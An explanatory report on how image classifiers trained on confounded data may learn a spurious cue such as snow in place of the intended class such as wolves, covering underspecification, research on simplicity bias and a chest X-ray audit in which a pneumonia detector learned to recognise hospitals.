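# Determining what an AI classifier's internal category refers to when its training data are confounded

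## The question, with an example of wolves and snow

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into classes, using a rule it learns from examples that people have labelled. If the property the designers care about always appears in those examples together with some other property, at least two rules fit the examples equally well, and a classifier that gets every example right may have learned either. Which rule did it learn, and what would make one answer the correct one? Machine-learning researchers approach this with experiments, and philosophers have written about how an inner state comes to be about one thing rather than another.

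In an invented example, engineers want a program that recognises wolves, so they train a neural network on 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of dogs. In data set A, every wolf stands in snow and every dog on grass. Data set B has the same totals, but 25 of the wolves stand on grass and 25 of the dogs in snow.

| | Wolf in snow | Wolf on grass | Dog in snow | Dog on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data set A | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
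| Data set B | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 |

After training on data set A, the network sorts all 1,000 photographs correctly. It may have learned to detect wolves, snow, or some combination of the two, since any of these would be expected to produce a perfect score. Snow is a confound here, meaning a property that occurs together with the intended property in the training data but is distinct from it.

The animals and the numbers are made up, but the difficulty is real. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) mentions a 2016 study of classifiers that may separate huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Researchers also build data like data set A on purpose. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative one does. The model trained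 on the remaining 4,038 examples learned to predict a positive review when the word "ambiance" appeared.

### How the network learns

The network receives the photograph as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A small photograph of 200 by 200 pixels becomes 120,000 numbers. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In this example, the last layer has two units, one for "wolf" and one for "dog", and a final step turns their activations into two probabilities that add up to one.

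At the start the weights are random and the outputs are useless. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the network's output with the label a person gave the photograph, and computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse the output fits the label. The most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give losses of about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.3. For every weight, the program works out whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over the whole collection of photographs many times. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) likewise describes deep learning as using many layers of activations and adjusting the connection strengths by following the slope of a function that measures how well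 the network performs.

No step in this procedure refers to wolves. The loss depends only on the output and the label. Suppose one network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 whenever there is snow and 0.1 whenever there is none, and another does the same for wolves. On data set A, both have a loss of 0.11 on every photograph, so the training program has no basis for selecting one over the other. (On data set B, their losses differ for 50 photographs.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

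### The internal category and its content

After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but its activations change with each new photograph. The network uses some state among these activations to sort a picture into the wolf class. The most obvious one is the "wolf" output unit. Earlier in the network, the state may be a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of the activations of many units in one layer. If the layer has 512 units, the direction is defined by 512 coefficients, and each photograph scores high or low on it. This report uses the term *internal category* for such a state, whether it is a unit or a direction.

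Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, would more often say "feature", but the word has too many uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of thing inside a network that are called features, including single neurons and directions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use the word both for a component of the model and for a property of the input, such as a curve. They recommend a distinction from philosophy between the *vehicle*, which is the inner thing that does the representing, and the *content*, which is what it represents. In the wolf example, the vehicle is easy to find, but the content is hard to determine. The output unit's name doesn't help, because the engineers chose it and could change it to "snow" without changing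 any activation.

One may doubt that so simple a device represents anything at all, partly because engineers and philosophers use the word "representation" differently. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that engineers apply it to almost any useful internal encoding, whereas philosophers usually require a state that both tracks some feature of the world and plays the right kind of role in the system. Freiesleben takes a middle course. He proposes that a part of a model represents a concept if the part becomes active when instances of the concept are present, and if removing or altering the part takes away or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. We can apply this test to the "wolf" unit using only the photographs of data set A. The unit is active whenever there is a wolf, and also whenever there is snow, since these are the same photographs.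 Removing it ruins the sorting of wolves from dogs and equally the sorting of snow from grass. The unit therefore meets both conditions for both concepts. The test is reasonable, but distinguishing the two concepts requires photographs that data set A does not contain.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks what the network has learned may be asking any of four things.

The designers wanted the classifier to detect wolves, so wolves are its intended target. This is a fact about the designers. No inspection of the weights could reveal it, and it would be the same if training had failed altogether. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) say that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations.

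*Which inputs does the classifier accept?* The answer is the set of all photographs for which the "wolf" output wins, including photographs nobody has taken yet. We know the answer for the 1,000 training pictures. For other pictures, somebody has to test the classifier, and the results can be strange. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that classify abstract patterns as "guitar" with high certainty, and do the same with images that look to people like noise, aeroplanes or food.

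A classifier's decision basis is the set of input features that cause its output. Two classifiers can accept the same pictures because of different features, if those features have always been present or absent together in the pictures tested. Geirhos and colleagues retell a similar story about rats. The rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling subtle shades of colour apart, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision at best. They were in fact smelling the paint, which led them to take the same turns as a rat that could see the colours. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability vanished.

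*What does the internal state represent?* This is the question of content. The decision basis does not by itself answer it, because a system can detect one thing by means of another. Suppose a birdwatcher hears a song and judges that there is a warbler in the hedge. She bases her judgement on the song, but the judgement is about the bird, and if the song came from a loudspeaker, she was wrong about the bird. In the same way, a network might represent wolves by responding to grey fur and a long muzzle. Perhaps it could also represent wolves by responding to snow, odd as that sounds, since on data set A snow is as reliable a sign of a wolf as the muzzle is. We would need an argument to show why one cue would do and the other would not.

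The four answers can all differ for one network. Suppose engineers test a network trained on data set A and find that it accepts every photograph with snow in it, and also photographs of dogs on white sand. They also find that it accepts each one because the lower half of the picture is bright. Then the intended target is wolves, the accepted inputs are pictures with snow or white sand, and the decision basis is brightness. The content is still open even with all the test results in, because they are compatible with several descriptions of it. The internal category could represent bright ground, in which case it was right every time, or snow, in which case it was wrong about the sand, or wolves, in which case it was wrong about every dog on snow or sand.

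### When an activation is a mistake

Under these descriptions, different responses count as errors. Suppose the "wolf" unit activates for a photograph of a dog in snow. This is an error if the category means "wolf", but correct if it means "snow". Now suppose the unit does not activate for a photograph of a wolf on grass. The network has missed a wolf if the category means "wolf", but has correctly registered that there is no snow if it means "snow".

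Philosophers call the first kind of case misrepresentation, and most of them hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) gives the example of an edge-detecting neuron, which misrepresents when it fires without an edge present or stays silent when there is one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes the possibility of misrepresentation among three criteria that a pattern of activation in an artificial network must meet to count as a representation. The other two are that the pattern carries information about the input and that it is useful to the system.

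The demand rules out the simplest theory of content, on which a state represents whatever sets it off. On that theory, the dog in snow and the dog on white sand are both part of what the unit represents, simply because they set it off, and no activation could ever be mistaken. Landau and Keren give the example of a state that dogs normally trigger and that a horse triggers in poor light. A theory of content has to explain what makes the state represent dogs, so that it misrepresents the horse, rather than dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, so that it represents the horse correctly. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. So a complete list of the accepted photographs, even if anyone could compile one, would not by itself give the content.

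On either reading, the program failed its engineers when it called the dog in snow a wolf, because they wanted a wolf detector. That failure doesn't settle whether the internal state is in error, since a snow detector wired to a sign reading "wolf" can still detect snow flawlessly.

### Shortcut learning

If the network relies on the snow, it is doing what Geirhos and colleagues call shortcut learning, in which a network acquires a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. They demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, one by shape, one by position and one by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures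 of the same kind. When the experimenters broke the link between position and class, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had been using position. The usual test could not have revealed this, because engineers normally set aside a random part of the data for testing, and that part has the same confound as the rest. Geirhos and colleagues also report real cases, such as networks that fail to recognise cows away from grass. In another case, a pneumonia detector did poorly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

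Definitions of a shortcut vary, and the choice can affect whether the snow counts as one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) defines spurious correlations as patterns that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the target function. The snow fits this definition well. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a spurious feature must carry information about the target during training that the core feature lacks. The snow in data set A would not count, because the animal already determines the label and the ground adds no information. Under either definition, "shortcut" describes the features a predictor relies on and does not settle what its internal states represent.

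A wolf alarm that detects snow can have the same test score as one that detects wolves, but once deployed, it can fail to go off all summer while wolves cross the pasture. Barez and colleagues warn that unless we examine the internal mechanisms, we may not be able to tell such cases apart until the failures occur.

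## Listing the candidates and measuring what the data leave open

The engineers can take the first step without looking inside the network. They list the properties that its internal category might represent, treat each one as a rule for answering "wolf", and count the training photographs that the rule would get wrong.

The list should include compounds as well as "wolf" and "snow". The network may have learned "wolf and snow", which accepts only wolves standing in snow, or "wolf or snow", which accepts every wolf and anything else standing in snow.

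| Candidate | Wolf in snow | Wolf on grass | Dog in snow | Dog on grass | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | yes | yes | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | yes | no | yes | no | 0 | 50 |
| Wolf and snow | yes | no | no | no | 0 | 25 |
| Wolf or snow | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | 25 |

In data set B, "wolf and snow" wrongly excludes the 25 wolves on grass, "wolf or snow" wrongly includes the 25 dogs in snow, and "snow" does both.

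As long as only the animal and the ground matter, these four are the only rules that fit data set A. Two yes-or-no properties allow four kinds of photograph. Data set A contains two of them, so a rule that fits can give either answer on each of the other two, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 rules. This is complete confounding, in which the intended target and the confound never occur without each other in the training data. If every wolf photograph also has an overcast sky and every dog photograph a clear one, there are eight kinds of photograph, six of which never occur, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. With a fourth such property, 16,384 rules fit. Most of these are bizarre, such as "a wolf, unless it is on grass under a clear sky", so the engineers have to list only the ones that a network might plausibly learn. Choosing them takes some knowledge of networks, because all of these rules fit the photographs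 equally well.

Data set B does better because it has 50 conflict cases, inputs on which the intended target and the confound point to different classes. But the table counts the errors each rule would make, and the network may not follow any of these rules exactly. A large network could also get a perfect training score by sorting by snow and memorising the 50 exceptions.

### How strongly the confound predicts the label

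The match probability, p, is the share of training examples in which the confound agrees with the label. It is 1 in data set A and 950/1,000 = 0.95 in data set B. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, convert this number, which they vary to see which cues a classifier picks up, into mutual information. Mutual information measures how much our uncertainty about the label shrinks once we know the confound. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For K equally common classes, with the mismatches spread evenly over the wrong classes, the formula is:

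I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

The first term is the uncertainty about the label before we look at the confound. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards: with probability p the label matches the confound, and with probability 1 − p it is one of the K − 1 other classes. For data set B, with two classes, this gives:

I = 1 + 0.95 × (−0.074) + 0.05 × (−4.322) ≈ 0.71 bits

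For data set A, the last two terms are zero and I is 1 bit, so the ground determines the label. In data set B, knowing the ground leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label, and knowing the animal removes it. Only these 0.29 bits give the training program a basis for selecting a wolf detector over a snow detector.

The number of bits for a given match probability depends on the number of classes. With two classes, p = 0.5 is chance and gives 0 bits. With ten classes, a confound that matches the label half the time is far better than chance and gives about 0.74 of a possible 3.32 bits. The formula does not account for the size of the collection. Five conflict cases among 100 photographs give the same 0.71 bits as 50 among 1,000, though a network can presumably memorise five pictures more easily than fifty.

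### Many networks with the same score

Data set A is an extreme example of what machine-learning researchers call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data (data from the same source that the engineers kept out of training) but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) gave the first full statement of the problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures but diverged on stress tests with altered or unusual ones. The journal version (D'Amour et al., 2022) also includes examples from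 medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) traces part of the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that all do well on one task. A Rashomon set contains models trained on the same data whose losses are within a small chosen margin of each other. For data set A, the set could include networks that follow any of the four rules in the table.

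Training the network ten times and comparing the results can reveal the problem only if the copies disagree on some picture that the engineers have. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes three properties of a set of equally accurate models: how many there are, how often they disagree on individual inputs, and whether they differ in decision basis. Comparing outputs cannot detect a difference in decision basis. The copies may also agree because all ten learned to detect snow.

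Later work has mostly tried to measure the effect or to allow for it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds to the statistics researchers use to decide whether one medical-imaging model beats another, so they need stronger evidence to claim that it does. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, lists the usual stress tests. Researchers can examine subgroups of the data, try data from a different source, or change one thing in an input and see whether the output changes inconsistently. Some stress tests predict real failures well, but researchers must first think of the change to test. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), the changes in performance on modified medical images correlated at 0.95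 with the changes on real images from a different scanner or patient group.

### Finding confounds that nobody listed

One way to find unlisted confounds is to strip the pictures down to a single feature and see whether a classifier can still predict the label. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, did this with four collections of photographs that researchers use to test vision-language models for gender bias. They made four reduced versions of every photograph:

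- for colour, they shrank the photograph to 8 × 8 pixels;
- for lighting, they shrank it in the same way and averaged the colour values within each patch;
- for objects, they replaced it with a list of the objects that a detection program found in it;
- for background, they blacked out the person.

They then balanced the numbers of women and men and trained a separate classifier on each version five times, using a different seed each time. Chance accuracy is 50 percent.

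| Collection | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

In all four collections, the objects around a person predict the person's gender best. Lighting is close to useless in three of them. The colour result for COCO-gender is weak evidence, since the accuracy varied by 3.9 points over the five runs. With two balanced classes, the classifier's accuracy serves as the match probability. If the errors fall evenly on both classes, 81.3 percent corresponds to about 0.30 bits. The true figure could be higher, because a better classifier might extract more from the same reduced pictures. To apply the method to the wolves, the engineers would black out the animals and train a classifier on what remained.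 Its accuracy should be about 100 percent on data set A and about 95 percent on data set B. The engineers would need to have thought of backgrounds, but not of snow in particular.

So the method still depends on a list, though a coarser one. Hirota and colleagues say they did not test composition, text on the picture or photographic style. They doubt that anyone can build a collection free of confounds, because many features are nearly impossible to annotate and balance, and aggressive removal can also take away informative cues. In the background test, a black patch still shows where the person stood and how much of the frame they filled, so accuracy above chance need not come from the scenery alone.

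A confound in the pictures may also have no effect on a given model. Hirota and colleagues tested this by altering one feature at a time, for instance by blurring the background or masking a tenth of the objects. They then measured how much a model's bias score changed. Altering features that predicted gender better tended to change the score more, but the correlation was only 0.31 for models that generate text and 0.54 for models that match pictures with captions. The strength of a confound in the data is therefore a rough guide to what a model responds to.

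Another approach starts from the finished classifier and needs no photographs. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for text descriptions that raise the probability of a chosen class. The search begins with a phrase such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws a picture from the phrase, and the classifier returns a probability for the class. A program turns the recent probabilities into a short comment, such as that confidence has risen but is still very low. One language model reads the comment and suggests a change, and another rewrites the phrase. The cycle repeats up to 1,000 times, or until the classifier has chosen the class for ten pictures in a row. The program also tests single words from the best phrases and keeps the five that score highest.

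Carnemolla and colleagues compared these words with the true class names for 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on a similarity scale where random words scored 0.03. Their method scored 0.64 for a ResNet-50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. A rival method with access to the weights and to images scored 0.77 for the ResNet-50 and 0.27 for the transformer. These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of success because, as Carnemolla and colleagues point out, a good method should return words that differ from the class name when the classifier relies on a confound. For example, water and marine animals often triggered the ResNet-50's "snorkel" class when no snorkel was present, and general scenes of typing triggered the transformer's "space bar" class whether or not the key was visible.

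Waterbirds offers a clearer test because the confound is known. Its makers pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds. The search began with "a picture of a bird", and another model described the pictures that scored highest. Frequent descriptions included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. Carnemolla and colleagues used the descriptions to identify training images whose background conflicted with their class, then retrained the classifier with more weight on the groups where it did worst. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 62.6 to 88.6 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for a method that uses the true group labels.

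The search does badly with cues that have no name. It failed on howler monkeys, whose photographs often contain dense foliage with subtle textures that are hard to describe. It is also slow, taking about 15 seconds a step on two high-end processors, or up to four hours for one class. If the image generator usually draws wolves in snow, the word "wolf" will get a high score from a classifier that detects only snow, and the result will falsely reassure the engineers. Hirota and colleagues avoided image generators because these generators add their own biases and may change several features at once. Anyone who uses such a search on the wolf classifier should look at the pictures as well as the words.

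### An audit of chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals. The study used 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2 percent at NIH, 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai and 1.0 percent in Indiana.

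Suppose we want to train on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together. The obvious candidates are "pneumonia" and "taken at Mount Sinai". In Zech and colleagues' counts, the hospital matches the label on 81 percent of the images. A rule that never diagnosed pneumonia would match on 90 percent, because only about one image in ten is positive. The match probability is therefore misleading here, and the formula for equally common classes doesn't apply. We can instead compute the mutual information directly from the counts. The label's uncertainty is about 0.48 bits, and knowing the hospital removes about 0.15 bits, roughly a third.

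Medical researchers usually avoid the problem of uneven classes by reporting the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. About 91 percent of the positive images come from Mount Sinai and about 80 percent of the negative ones from NIH. Ranking by hospital alone therefore orders 73 percent of the positive-negative pairs correctly and ties another 25 percent, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 on their test images for a model that used only the hospital.

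A network can use the hospital as a cue only if the image reveals it. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of those from Mount Sinai. Cropping out the metal token that technicians place on the patient would not have hidden the hospital, because many other parts of the image also revealed it. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 percent certainty.

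The pneumonia network's performance is consistent with reliance on which hospital an image came from. Trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. When all the images come from one hospital, knowing the hospital cannot help rank the patients. On images from Indiana, the AUC was 0.815.

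The hospitals differ in many ways, so these comparisons leave other explanations open. Zech and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They drew five training collections, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. Because only the division of cases changed, this is much stronger evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

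A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable scans from the inpatient wards apart from those of the emergency department with 100 percent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 versus 32.8 percent). Even in this careful audit, the researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Mount Sinai also labelled a scan positive if the radiologist's report merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so part of what the network learned about hospitals may have been a difference in labelling. The Indiana test had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its results have a wide margin of error.

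Testing at another hospital also cannot expose a confound that exists at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network might learn to detect the tube and do well on patients who already have one, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### What happened before the training data

A count of errors in data set A covers only the photographs in that set. We have assumed so far that the wolf network starts from random weights, but engineers often take a network already trained on a much larger collection of pictures and train it further on their own. Zech and colleagues did this with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

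Pretraining can favour one candidate over another even though all four make no errors in data set A. Suppose the pretraining data contained thousands of wolves on grass, in forests and in zoos. The network may then already have a direction in its activations that separates wolves from dogs, and further training may only connect this direction to the "wolf" output. If most of the wolves in the pretraining data stood in snow, the network may instead already associate wolves with snow, and even the 50 conflict cases of data set B might not separate the two. The 1,000 photographs, the error counts and the mutual information are the same whichever pretraining data the network had.

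D'Amour and colleagues compared versions of BERT, a language model, and found that the random seed used in pretraining affected which shortcuts the model relied on after it had learned its final task. An audit of the final task's data could not have detected that difference. To cover pretraining, the engineers would also have to audit the pretraining data, which they cannot do if they have received only the weights.

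## Predicting which feature the network will learn

All four rules fit data set A, but a network trained on it is more likely to learn some than others. At the start, the random weights give every photograph a probability somewhere near 0.5. Each photograph then pushes the weights towards the correct label, and the strength of the push is proportional to the gap between 1 and the probability the network gives that label, which is about 0.5 early on. Bright ground probably affects many units even when the weights are random, so small changes are enough to connect it to the "wolf" output. Recognising a muzzle requires several layers to work together. If the network comes to give the correct label a probability of 0.99 from the snow alone, the gap shrinks to 0.01 and the push to a fiftieth of its early strength, so little remains to make the network learn about muzzles.

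Researchers have often observed networks learning easy features first. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites several experiments in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), transformers, the type of network behind most language models, typically learn interactions among a few inputs before interactions among many. The same paper calls this preference for simple solutions, known as simplicity bias, "still not fully explained".

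### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is the share of training examples in which it points to the correct label. For a confound this is the match probability, so snow has a predictivity of 1 in data set A and 0.95 in data set B, while the animal has a predictivity of 1 in both. A feature's *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it. If a network relies on a feature more than its predictivity justifies, Hermann and colleagues attribute the excess to availability.

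Anyone with the labels can calculate a feature's predictivity. Its availability depends on the network as well as the pictures, and researchers disagree about how to measure it. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) reviews the definitions of a "simple" feature. Some researchers count the straight pieces in the boundary between classes, some count the parameters of the smallest network that can learn the feature, and others check how well a linear classifier can read the feature from a network before training. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, since they all reflect how much information it takes to describe the function.

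### Early experiments

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They gave the pictures to two kinds of untrained image network and trained probes on the activations. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a network's activations carry some piece of information. Even in the untrained networks, probes identified colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of the features each predicted the label perfectly, as the animal and the ground do in data set A. After training, probes identified colour more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. In some layers, the feature that probes identified less accurately was also harder to identify than before training, although it predicted every label.

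The experimenters also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. A weighted sum of the first 16 digits was enough to extract the easy feature, while the difficult feature required a non-linear combination of the other 16. The difficult feature matched the label in 90 percent of cases, and the experimenters varied how often the easy one did. The network already relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label in only 80 percent of cases. Because this was a small network with 256 training examples, the exact point at which it switched features should not be assumed to apply to photographs.

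Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference. They joined pairs of pictures so that one class always showed a handwritten zero with a car, and the other a handwritten one with a truck. After training four types of image network on 50,000 such pairs, they shuffled either the digits or the vehicles among the examples. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect on the outputs. The vehicles could be learned too, since one of the four types reached 95.4 percent accuracy when only the vehicles distinguished the classes.

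In another of their experiments, the features had the same predictivities as in data set B. One simple feature predicted the label with 95 percent accuracy, and many complex features each predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple one. They scored between 98 and almost 100 percent on the training data, apparently because they had memorised many of the exceptions, but only about 95 percent on new data. Their accuracy fell to 50 percent when the experimenters shuffled the simple feature. When trained without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100 percent on new data. Combining several independently trained networks didn't solve the problem, because all of them ignored the complex features.

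Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each fully determined the class. They then tested the networks on every combination of these features and scored each feature separately, by the share of pictures on which the network's output agreed with it. In a test set with equal numbers of wolves on snow, wolves off snow, dogs on snow and dogs off snow, a snow detector would agree with the ground on 100 percent of the pictures and with the animal on 50 percent. A network that learned "wolf and snow" would score 75 percent on both features, but so would one that learned "wolf or snow", so the scores alone cannot distinguish these two rules.

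With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100 percent on colour and 33.3 percent on each other feature. Two of the three types of network came close. The third, a ResNet, also strongly preferred colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten repetitions with different starting weights gave much the same result.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of each feature. They looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn the labels with less than 1 percent error. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Their explanation relies on an earlier theoretical result about the functions that networks compute when their weights are random:

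p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here p(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants. The bound falls exponentially as f becomes more complex. Many more settings of the weights therefore produce a colour detector than a more complex orientation detector, and training is more likely to find a colour detector.

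As a check, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that had learned one feature, added random changes to the weights and trained them again on the confounded pictures. Networks that had learned shape, scale or orientation drifted towards colour as the changes grew, while those that had learned colour kept using it. Shape withstood the changes better than scale, although networks had preferred scale to shape, so the order of resistance only roughly matches the order of preference. The results on photographs of faces were less clear. Networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but none of the three accounted for their perfect score on ordinary test pictures. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that another, unlabelled feature also predicted the class.

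### How availability trades against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues varied the features' reliability and availability independently. Their artificial data contained a core feature, which predicted the correct label 90 percent of the time, and a shortcut that was at most equally reliable. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal statistical classifier would have relied on the shortcut to some degree, so they measured only how far a network's reliance on it exceeded that amount.

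When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This happened, for example, when a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The excess reliance on the shortcut grew as the experimenters added layers, and it was much smaller in networks with purely linear units.

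For a simplified network, Hermann and colleagues derived how the two properties trade off. Let a be a feature's amplification, and let μ be the distance of each class average from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A larger μ means less overlap between the classes and so a higher predictivity. For features 1 and 2, the difference in the network's sensitivity has the same sign as

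a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The network therefore depends more on the feature with the larger product aμ. Predictivities of 0.80 and 0.90 correspond to μ of about 0.84 and 1.28. The network will depend more on a shortcut that is right 80 percent of the time than on a core feature that is right 90 percent of the time if the shortcut is more than 1.28/0.84 ≈ 1.5 times as available. In a linear network, the difference in sensitivity is always zero.

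The derivation assumes a very wide two-layer network and uses several approximations. It gives the direction of the preference but not a usable estimate of its size. A feature that is always right has an infinite μ, so the formula does not apply directly to the wolf example. If labelling mistakes lowered the animal's predictivity to 0.99, its μ would be about 2.33, compared with 1.64 for snow at 0.95. The network would then favour snow if snow were more than about 1.4 times as available as the animal.

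Size is one source of availability in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it favoured whichever object covered more of the picture, even when that object's colour was the less reliable sign of the class. They also tested Waterbirds, a collection of images with birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When they raised the background's predictivity while keeping the bird's at 0.99, accuracy on conflict cases fell much further than it would have for an ideal statistical classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had the same weakness.

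### What later work has changed

The early experiments left open whether a larger training collection would help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description consists of a rule and the corrections needed where the rule's predictions are off. Apart from a term that is the same for every rule, its length is

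L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule in bits, N is the number of examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example. On data set A, D is zero for both "wolf" and "snow", so the shorter rule wins however many photographs the engineers collect. On data set B, D is still zero for "wolf", but for "snow" it is the 0.29 bits that the ground leaves open. Over 1,000 photographs that adds up to 286 bits. "Wolf" wins only if it takes less than 286 bits more to describe than "snow". With 10,000 photographs in the same proportions, the allowance rises to about 2,860 bits. Memorising the exceptions would save almost nothing, because it takes about 282 bits just to specify which 50 photographs out of 1,000 they are.

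Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with two added cues, a colour and a small watermark, and report that networks switched from one feature to another much as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data can do harm, because a complicated cue that reveals where a picture came from, such as the watermark, may become worth learning only when the training set is large.

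This account is hard to reconcile fully with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks had enough data to learn the complex features but still didn't switch to them. Perhaps they needed even more examples, or perhaps ordinary training does not find the shortest description. Paren's results suggest the second explanation, at least for transformers. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could slow a transformer's learning so much that its final accuracy fell.

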